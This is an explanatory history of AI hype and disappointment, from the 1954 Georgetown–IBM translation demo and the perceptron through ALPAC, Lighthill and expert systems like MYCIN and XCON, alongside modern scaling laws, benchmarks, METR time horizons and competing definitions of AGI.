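# AI hype and disappointment, from the perceptron to GPT-6

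## Benchmarks, scaling, AGI and the idea of a hype cycle

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do what people need intelligence to do. Since the 1950s, researchers, companies and journalists have repeatedly announced that a new AI system was close to matching the human mind. Within months or years, many of them, or their critics, have called the same system a letdown, meaning that it fell short of expectations, whether or not it improved on earlier systems. A few of these disappointments reduced funding and interest across the whole field, a condition that people in AI call an "AI winter". The earliest cases involved translation programs and the perceptron, a simple neural network, while the recent ones involve language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

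### How a language model learns

A language model takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. Picking a likely token, adding it to the text and running the model again, over and over, produces writing. The model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine the output. Large models have many billions of parameters.

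Developers set those numbers mainly in a first stage called pretraining. They feed the network very large amounts of text and, at each point, adjust the parameters slightly to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. The network learns grammar and geography without anyone programming them in, to the extent that they help with prediction. Engineers track progress with the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over text not used in training. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. The loss cannot reach zero because human writing is not fully predictable.

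The loss is what the famous scaling laws are about. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and plotted the loss against size, data and computing power. When data was plentiful, the loss L of a model with N parameters followed a simple curve:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so a model twice the size has a loss about 5% lower. For computing power, used in the best way, the exponent is 0.05. Ten times the computing power therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving it would take 2^20, roughly a million times as much, if the curve held that far. Kaplan and colleagues guessed, with a wide margin of error, that the curve would break down at or before about a trillion parameters.

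These returns are small, and the paper noted that they diminish. People were impressed by the regularity of the trend, which held across eight orders of magnitude of computing power. A laboratory could train small models, extend the trend line and estimate the loss of a far larger model before paying to train it.

But the line forecasts prediction error, which is not what people buy a chatbot for. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would mean better performance on useful language tasks. They thought smooth curves might hide sudden changes in ability, and that a small drop in loss could matter a great deal once the unavoidable part was subtracted. The scaling laws are also less general than the word "law" suggests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the curves as local fits whose slope changes with the conditions. Even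 if the scaling laws still hold, the 2020 measurements don't show that usefulness will rise at a known rate.

A pretrained model only continues text, so developers train it further to follow instructions. Since about 2024 they have also trained the leading models at length on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. The model makes many attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This method, called reinforcement learning, produces reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before answering, often over pages of intermediate steps. Developers struggle to use the method when nobody can say exactly what counts as success, or when success takes a long time to judge, for instance in picking a new line of research, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue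 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains.

### Benchmarks, harnesses and two composite measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, such as a thousand school mathematics problems with known answers, scored the same way for every system. They are cheap to run and easy to repeat. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) credits benchmarks with much of AI's progress, but observes that people who optimise for one number take shortcuts on everything it doesn't measure. On Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, the winning models are often too specialised to use on the real problem behind the contest.

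Benchmarks also saturate, meaning they no longer tell the best models apart. Once those models score 97% and 98%, a few faulty questions can account for the gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that benchmarks also can't separate models near 0%, where models of very different ability all fail.

A model's test score also depends on its harness, the software that feeds it the task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. If the harness can run code, the model can try a program, read the error message and fix the mistake. Otherwise it has to write the program correctly without testing it. Two honest testers can therefore publish different scores for the same model if they use different harnesses. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends testing the whole system, since that is what people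 use. It concedes that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, which is awkward because a person doesn't become more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

Percentages on a benchmark have no obvious meaning in the world, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to supply one. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the procedure. Testers time skilled people on each task and run each model on it about eight times. They then fit a curve for the model's probability of success p against the human time t,

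p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t)),

and read off the t at which p is one half. If a model succeeds on half of the tasks that take an engineer an hour, its time horizon is one hour, even if it needs only three minutes.

People often misread this number. In a note from METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors stressed that it does not show how long an AI can work alone, and that people should not hand over every task below the horizon, because some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. The estimates are also imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at its screen than for software tasks. Long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set that January, it had measured human times for only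 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

The trend is more robust than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the growth on the chart took relatively little progress.

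*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models continued to improve rapidly on tasks that a program can check.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks, 41 by Epoch AI's count in mid-2026, into one scale. Its statistical method comes from school testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. If one model has taken only an easy benchmark and another only a hard one, Epoch can use the scores of models that took both to estimate how much harder the second is, and then place all the models on the same scale. Epoch AI fixed the arbitrary units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5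 at 150. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. The index remains useful after any single benchmark saturates, but, like the benchmarks themselves, it overstates the ability of a model whose developer trained it towards the popular tests.

### Three definitions of AGI

Most of the grand promises concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to Burnell and colleagues, Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper, and the researcher Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. Many definitions have appeared since, and three matter most here.

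OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". This ties the term to something economists can in principle observe, but it leaves gaps. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues point out in *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023) that some abilities have no clear price, and that a system might be able to do a job that law or custom keeps it from doing. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI than the charter did.

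The ARC Prize organisation, which builds on Chollet's work, rejects the economic test. Its *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". The organisation argues that enough training data can produce skill at almost any known task, so skill reflects the developers' effort, and only quick learning of something unfamiliar shows intelligence. Its benchmarks are puzzles that people find easy. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) requires an AI to solve environments it has never encountered, and compares the number of actions the AI takes with the number humans need.

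Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided AGI into levels instead of setting a single threshold. They rate a system by how well it performs across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. "Emerging" AGI equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled human. "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, on most tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the remaining levels: the 90th percentile for "Expert", the 99th for "Virtuoso" (since renamed "Exceptional"), and better than every human for "Superhuman".

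Whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that that year's language models were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues put the same models at the lowest level of AGI and judged that OpenAI's threshold was three levels higher. A hypothetical model might, after training on millions of examples, do most office jobs better than the people who hold them, yet struggle for hours with a simple new game that a child masters in minutes. It would have a strong claim to be AGI under OpenAI's charter but none under ARC Prize's definition. On DeepMind's scale, the answer would depend on how much weight the examiner gave to learning.

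*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) takes a real claim, that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and tests it against several families of definitions. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. The learning-efficiency and ladder definitions did not, and the economic definition required evidence of replaced labour that the claim did not provide. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise illustrates the problem but does not settle whether any later model is AGI. Still, the paper is right that more evidence about what a model can do will not end a disagreement over what counts as AGI. It also matters who chooses the definition, because investors listen when a company declares AGI.

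Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The closest match on DeepMind's scale is the top level, which includes tasks beyond any human ability, according to Fortune (2024).

### Hype, promises and moving goalposts

The usual model of how excitement turns into disappointment is the hype cycle, from the consultancy Gartner. A breakthrough raises expectations steeply to a "peak of inflated expectations". They then collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" and recover slowly as people find out what the technology is good for, until it settles into ordinary use. *AI in the hype cycle* (2019), from HIIG, a Berlin research institute for internet and society, applies the model to AI and blames the field's slumps mainly on broken promises and, to a lesser extent, on weak computers.

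The curve is a poor forecasting tool, though it makes an appealing story about AI. Its expectations axis has no unit and its time axis has no dates, so an observer can place a technology almost anywhere and never be proved wrong. In 2016 the venture investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts and found that only a handful of more than 200 technologies had followed the curve even roughly. Many appeared on the charts once and never again. AI also fits the curve badly, because expectations for it have risen and crashed several times. The HIIG article suggested in 2019 that the field was in "late summer" with a new winter threatening, but a boom followed.

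Sociologists of technology study how promises affect a technology's development while people still believe them. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) argue that promises supply much of the momentum behind new technology, especially before there is a product, when investors must keep paying for something of unproven use. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) introduced a collection of such studies in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. In their view, promises attract money and staff, and so influence what gets built. A laboratory's expectation that scaling will work, for example, leads it to raise funds and build a larger model. Founders therefore have a reason to promise more than they are sure of, since a modest forecast may never raise the money needed to test it. This does not mean that disappointment must come in regular waves. Brown, writing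 about biotechnology, described researchers as buffeted between hype and disappointment, but admitted that this picture might be exaggerated.

Sometimes a machine does what its makers promised and people are unimpressed anyway. The historian Pamela McCorduck called this the "AI effect": whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers, for example, there was "a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". On this account, critics change the standard once a machine meets it. Chollet thinks they were right to be unimpressed. People have to learn to play excellent chess, so doing it is good evidence of a general ability to learn. A chess program gets its skill from its programmers, so its play is not evidence of that ability. Each account can be true of different cases. Critics have changed the standard only if they named a test in advance and dropped it when a machine passed. Useful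 AI also tends to stop being called AI, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has remarked, so its successes are not counted as successes of AI.

People may call a model disappointing because it falls short of what was promised or because it improves too little on its predecessor, and either can happen without the other. Suppose a company hints that its next model will score 90 on a benchmark where the last one scored 60, and the new model scores 75. The model has improved by 15 points, half the gain the company hinted at, so it would be false to report either that AI has stalled or that everything went to plan. Checking the promise requires a record of what people said beforehand, in their own words. Checking the improvement requires testing the old and new systems on the same unsaturated benchmark, with comparable harnesses.

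## Machine translation and the perceptron, 1954–1973

### The 1954 demonstration

IBM published the promises made for the Georgetown–IBM translation machine in a press release, and reporters copied them. On 7 January 1954, in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed English translations, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Plumb (1954) reported in the New York Times, in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, that the system had a vocabulary of only 250 words, but that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number it could store.

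Leon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist behind the project, admitted that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other. But he forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" machine translation in important areas of several languages might well be an accomplished fact. IBM's Cuthbert Hurd expected to have a special translating computer ready in three to five years. Dostert also guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the fullest history of the event, could not establish how confident Dostert was of that figure. IBM's release included a warning, which few newspapers repeated, that even this small part of two languages had taken two and a half times as many instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile.

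Each entry in the program's dictionary carried numeric codes that determined which of six rules the computer applied. It could keep the Russian word order, swap two neighbouring words, choose between two English words based on the next word, choose based on the previous word, drop a word, or insert one. For example, the Russian word *o* can mean "about" or "of". Its code, 141, made the computer check the previous word's entry for 241 or 242. The entry for *nauka* ("science") carried 242, so the computer chose the second meaning and printed "science of".

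Dostert and his colleague Paul Garvin chose the sentences carefully. Garvin later published 49 of them, and Hutchins (1994) notes in *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954* that none of the sentences was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause. The dictionary included only the English words that suited these sentences. Most of the examples came from organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They prepare TNT out of coal" and "TNT is prepared out of coal". With more dictionary entries, the program could have translated other chemistry sentences of the same form. The livelier sentences about politics and courts-martial, which journalists preferred to quote, depended on entries that the team had written for the occasion.

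A real program produced the translations in the 1954 Georgetown demonstration, so it was not a fraud. But its designers wrote the program already knowing the test sentences, so its score on them gave almost no information about how it would handle other Russian sentences. Hutchins calls the demonstration a showcase, and it succeeded in attracting funding. The CIA provided about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million more. The Georgetown researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

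### What ALPAC found

Ten years later, the agencies funding this work asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess the results, and the Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as going from Russian text to useful English text with no human translator or editor. The committee concluded that, by this definition, nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine or was likely to do so soon. When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, people had to correct it, and the corrected version took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

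The committee's samples of machine output are hard to read. From a Russian article on space biology, the US Air Force's system produced "cages of different fabrics" where the author meant cells of different tissues, and a system installed at a European laboratory in Italy rendered the Russian for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, had 18 Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian rate sentences for intelligibility on a nine-point scale, without telling them which translations came from a machine. Three human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and three machine translations averaged 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. In a separate test on physics texts, readers of raw machine output were 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was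 29% lower.

Raw output was cheap to produce, though, so the committee worked out whether it saved money once someone paid for the readers' time. The saving S per 1,000 Russian words is

S = C_H − C_M − W·N·(T_M − T_H),

where C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is a reader's hourly pay, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours each needs to read the machine and the human version. The committee put the costs at $21.60 and $7.63, the pay at $10 an hour, and the reading times at 0.16 and 0.08 hours. That gives S = 13.97 − 0.80N. Machine output therefore saved money for up to 17 readers and lost it from the 18th. One agency sent out 175 copies of most of its translations, and with 175 readers the loss comes to about $126 per 1,000 words. This assumes that everybody who received a copy read it through, which is doubtful, because the same committee complained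 that agencies were translating material nobody read.

Human editing improved the machine translations but made them more expensive than human translation. Edited machine translation cost the Air Force about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 from outside contractors and about $22 from a government translation service. That service used only about 300 of its 4,000 translators in an average month, so there was no shortage of translators.

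The committee did not always treat the evidence fairly. It printed sentences from the 1954 system beside output from 1964 and pointed out that the older ones read better. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that this compared a system built for a few dozen sentences with general systems working on unprepared text, some of them still experimental. The comparison therefore can't show that the field had gone backwards, though it does show that the 1954 result was a poor forecast. Hutchins points out that in the committee's own trial eight translators found correcting machine output harder than translating, eight found it easier and six saw no difference, yet the report's main text quotes a scathing complaint at length.

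ALPAC was right on the main question. The three to five years Dostert had predicted were long past, and the translations were poor. The committee did not call the goal impossible, and it quoted Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT, as convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical. It still recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics as a science, and supporting practical aids such as computer-made glossaries.

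Funding for machine translation mostly stopped anyway, and Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that "the bloom is now off the rose." ALPAC put past government spending at $20 million, though Hutchins finds that only $12 to 13 million of this went to American research on machine translation. Federal funding on that scale did not return for about twenty years. But the projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, before ALPAC reported, and Georgetown had received nothing after 1963. Work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. The report sped up a decline that had already begun, and it convinced outsiders that the whole idea had failed.

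### The perceptron

In July 1958 translation was promised again, this time from a machine that would learn instead of following rules written by linguists. The US Navy was paying Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, to develop the perceptron. On 8 July the New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Later models were expected to recognise people, call out their names and instantly translate speech from one language into another. The Navy hoped to build a first version, able to read and write, in about a year for $100,000.

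Reporters saw a simulation on an ordinary computer, an IBM 704, which received cards with a square on the left or right. According to Visionary Marketing (2024), a marketing site that retells the Times report, the machine made no distinction during the first fifty trials, then began to register "Q" for left and "O" for right. Rosenblatt's team went on to build a physical machine, the Mark I, which sorted simple images. It had 400 light sensors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

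Rosenblatt (1962) blamed the newspapers for the gap. In the preface to his book, he compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. But he was partly responsible. In the summer of 1958, he announced in his laboratory's own magazine the coming birth of a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control" (Rosenblatt, 1958). The article ran under a line promising that the machine would respond like the human mind. An editor may have written that line, but the announcement is in the article itself.

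The mechanism itself is simple. Each sensor sends a number x, which is 1 if it sees light and 0 if it doesn't. The perceptron multiplies each x by an adjustable weight w, adds the results and a further adjustable number b, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. To train it, someone shows it an example whose correct answer t is known. If the output is y, every weight changes by

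w ← w + (t − y)·x, and b ← b + (t − y).

A correct answer leaves the weights unchanged. If the output was 0 and should have been 1, the weights of the lit sensors go up by one. If it was 1 and should have been 0, they go down by one.

Take two lights, and let the task be to output 1 when at least one of them is on. All the weights start at zero, and the trainer shows the cases (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) in that order, over and over. The perceptron makes only four mistakes:

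| Pass | Lights | Total | Output | Correct answer | New w₁, w₂, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

On the fourth pass, every answer is right and the weights stop changing. People found this exciting because nobody had told the machine what "at least one" means. But the rule works only if a teacher knows every answer, so the machine does not learn "without any human training".

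The rule is also guaranteed to find weights that solve the task if any exist. If b is treated as the weight of a sensor that is always lit, the weights form a single arrow w and each example forms another. Suppose some arrow u, of length 1, gets every example right with a margin of at least γ, and no example is longer than R. Each correction moves w at least γ further in the direction of u, so after k corrections w has moved at least kγ that way. Corrections happen only when w points the wrong way for the example, so each one increases the squared length of w by at most R². After k corrections, w is therefore at most R√k long. An arrow can't reach further in one direction than its whole length, so kγ ≤ R√k, which means k ≤ R²/γ². In the example above, R² is 3 and a margin of one third is possible, so training makes at most 27 corrections.

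### Exclusive-or and what Minsky and Papert proved

Everything depends on the "if". Change the task so that the output should be 1 when exactly one light is on. Logicians call this exclusive-or. Correct answers would need all of the following:

- neither light on: b ≤ 0
- only the first on: w₁ + b > 0
- only the second on: w₂ + b > 0
- both on: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, or w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is zero or less, −b is zero or more, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be above zero. But the last line requires it to be zero or less. No weights can satisfy all the lines, so the training rule would keep adjusting the weights forever.

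Adding a fixed unit that switches on only when both lights are on resolves this contradiction. If the unit has a weight of −2 and each light has a weight of 1, the totals for the four cases are 0, 1, 1 and 0, as required. Rosenblatt's machines already had a layer of fixed units between the sensors and the adjustable weights, so the contradiction did not finish the perceptron, although people often say it did.

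In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of lit sensors is odd (exclusive-or with many lights) only if at least one of its fixed units watches every sensor. They also proved that to tell whether a figure is all in one piece, some unit must watch more and more sensors as the picture grows. This was a serious blow, because the perceptron's appeal lay in combining many small, local pieces of evidence.

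The theorems apply only to machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Networks with several adjustable layers can easily compute exclusive-or, but in 1969 nobody had a good way to train them. Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected the extension to several layers to prove "sterile", but they offered no proof. In the 1980s researchers showed that this expectation was wrong by training such networks with a method called back-propagation.

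The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who studied the controversy over Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*, thinks that the "official history", in which the book showed that neural networks had to be abandoned, grew out of the rise of symbolic AI. In this rival approach, programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Minsky was one of its leaders, and its supporters controlled laboratories and grants. They gained legitimacy from the story that mathematics had settled the matter. Specialists interpreted the results in several ways, and people rewrote the history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s. The timing supports Olazaran, because two of the main American groups, Bernard Widrow's at Stanford and Charles Rosen's at the Stanford Research Institute, had moved to other problems before the book appeared. Still, the mathematics was correct and the machines did have the limits the book described,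 so the politics can explain only why people drew such a broad conclusion from them.

### The Lighthill report and the replies

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI. In the *Lighthill Report* (1972), he presented his assessment as a lay person's view after two months of reading the literature. He split the field into three parts: industrial automation, computer models of the brain, and research that claimed to join the two, chiefly the building of general-purpose robots. He approved of the first two and criticized the third. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) notes that he saw tangible gains in industrial automation.

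Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. A program choosing among ten options at each of ten steps faces ten billion possible sequences, so a method that works on a toy problem can fail on a real one. He also counted machine translation among the worst disappointments, relying on the 1966 ALPAC report.

The council published Lighthill's survey in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) alongside comments from four researchers, who disagreed with one another as well as with him. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland defended the middle part, which Lighthill had condemned, as basic research in its own right. Christopher Longuet-Higgins thought the real value of AI lay in what it could teach about the mind, and proposed the name "cognitive science". Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, disliked the label "artificial intelligence"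 and wanted AI research to face no ban and get no special access to money. Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh laboratory had the most to lose, argued for the work itself.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI who worked at Stanford, attacked Lighthill's three-way division. His *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* argues that problem-solving can be studied apart from both its applications and how brains do it. Lighthill's scheme had no place for such a subject, so it could only look like a failed bridge between applications and the study of brains. This is a good reply to the classification, but it is less effective against the problem of combinatorial explosion. McCarthy answered that AI researchers had always known about that problem, which is true, but they had made their promises while knowing about it.

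The survey was also less independent than it looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. He also traces the criticisms to Lighthill's career-long principle that the best research stays close to practical problems. A reviewer with that principle would probably have criticized the middle category whatever its results. Lighthill may still have been right about the robots, but his verdict was not a neutral measurement of AI's progress.

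### Was there a first AI winter?

In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), the historian Thomas Haigh disputes the usual account that funding for AI and interest in it dried up from about 1974 to 1980, after ALPAC and Lighthill exposed the field's failure to deliver. He does agree that the field's leaders spectacularly overestimated their methods, above all Herbert Simon in his forecasts of human-level machines.

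Haigh counted members of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, near the supposed depth of the AI winter, it had 3,500, or one in eleven of the association's members. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the 1977 international AI conference. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in books throughout the 1970s, after a few flat years in the mid-1960s, a period people usually remember as a golden age.

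These membership figures don't directly measure grants, and some grants did shrink. In Britain, the council used Lighthill's report to justify withdrawing support from Michie's laboratory, and Haigh writes that this was the purpose of commissioning it. In the United States, the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, had paid for most of the work at MIT and Stanford with few conditions. In 1973 Congress, worried by the military's influence over universities during the Vietnam War, barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military use. That would have cut the elite laboratories' funding even if their programs had worked. TWiT, a podcast network that interviewed Haigh, describes the result as a funding "frost" at a few famous places. Graduates of those places gave the keynote lectures and wrote the memoirs, which may be why the period is remembered as bad for the whole field.

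If an AI winter requires a fall in both funding and interest, the 1970s don't qualify on this evidence. Machine translation in the United States after 1966 comes much closer, though it was one branch of the field and had begun losing funding earlier. Haigh presents his membership counts as only a first step, and full figures for AI funding across countries would test his case better. In a sequel, also in Communications of the ACM, he dates the real winter from the collapse of the much larger expert systems boom of the 1980s.

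## Expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1980–1993

Expert systems are programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow job. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh counts the collapse of the boom in these systems as the real AI winter. Researchers had concluded that general methods of reasoning could not get past the combinatorial explosion without a great deal of knowledge about the subject at hand. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the best-known promoter of expert systems, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a professional.

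### How a chain of rules works

An expert system stores its knowledge as a list of if–then rules. A separate program, the inference engine, applies whichever rules fit the facts of a case. To build the list, a "knowledge engineer" interviews a specialist, drafts rules and runs them on test cases. When an answer is wrong, the engineer traces the rules that led to it and asks the specialist what to change.

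Here are three rules, simplified from the kind in MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on antibiotics:

1. If the patient takes drugs that suppress the immune system, then the patient's defences are weak.
2. If the bacterium is rod-shaped and gram-negative (a laboratory staining result), and the patient's defences are weak, then the bacterium is *Pseudomonas*, with certainty 0.6.
3. If the bacterium may be *Pseudomonas*, then include the antibiotic gentamicin.

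MYCIN's engine works backwards from the question of which drug to give. Rule 3 applies only if *Pseudomonas* is a possibility. Rule 2 could establish that, but it needs the staining result, which the doctor has typed in, and the state of the patient's defences, which the doctor has not. Rule 1 needs a fact that only the doctor knows, so the program prints a question about immune-suppressing drugs. If the doctor types "yes", rules 1, 2 and 3 apply in turn and gentamicin goes on the list. A doctor who doubts the advice can have the program print the rules behind it.

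If the doctor is only 0.8 sure of the staining result, rule 2 gives its conclusion a certainty of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If another rule supports the same conclusion with certainty 0.4, it closes 0.4 of the remaining gap to 1, so the total becomes 0.48 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.48), or about 0.69. These certainties are specialists' judgements, not frequencies counted in patients.

Gentamicin can damage the kidneys. The three rules do not mention kidneys, so a system with only these rules would recommend the drug even to a patient with kidney failure. MYCIN had many more rules, including checks for pregnancy and liver disease, but no rule base covers every case. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that systems like MYCIN often contain no statement of the limits of their knowledge. Researchers call a system brittle when its answers become unreliable, without warning, at the edge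 of what its rules cover.

### MYCIN against the specialists

An early test of MYCIN on blood infections was hard to interpret because it was not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) hid the prescribers' identities in the next test, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed for all ten patients from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatments the patients had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing that a computer had produced some of them.

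| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases where most judges accepted the treatment (of 10) | Treatable infections left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, at 65%, against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members. But it beat the best of them by just two ratings out of 80, and the reported significance test shows only that the ten prescribers were not all equally good. The judges also disagreed too much for any prescriber to score close to 100%. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, and the other four marked it unacceptable. The results suggest that MYCIN chose drugs about as well as a good specialist and used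 fewer than the hospital's own doctors, who gave two or three in eight of the ten cases.

But the test began after someone had examined the patient and written up the findings. Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept the program, what it would cost and what its legal status would be. MYCIN never entered routine care. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, points out that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job. If choosing a treatment takes 5% of the working day, a perfect program saves at most that 5%, minus the time spent typing answers into it. Three decades later, IBM also had trouble getting Watson into hospitals.

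### XCON and the cost of keeping it right

XCON, by contrast, became part of daily business. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold its VAX computers in so many combinations that customers ordered incompatible parts or forgot essential ones. Technical editors had to check the orders, which caused a bottleneck, and several attempts to automate the checking had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built a rule-based program for the job, first called R1. It worked forwards from the order, applying rules until it had a complete, valid configuration.

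Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, and puts the savings at $25 million a year. DEC claimed more than $40 million, but that figure included a related system. XCON was a success by either figure, and almost every article and textbook on expert systems cited it.

*R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside DEC, reports that R1 had about 750 rules on delivery in 1980 and 2,500 about four years later. (Haigh's figure of 480 for the first release counts only configuration rules, which probably explains the difference.) By 1987 there were 6,200, and about half of them changed every year as DEC's products changed, which comes to about 12 changes every working day. Each change could break rules that already worked. A base of 750 rules has about 281,000 pairs that might interfere with each other, and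 a base of 6,200 has about 19 million. Most pairs never interact in practice, but maintainers have to know which ones do.

DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain XCON themselves. The company then set up a training programme with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems, and it had designed a new rule language to make XCON easier to change.

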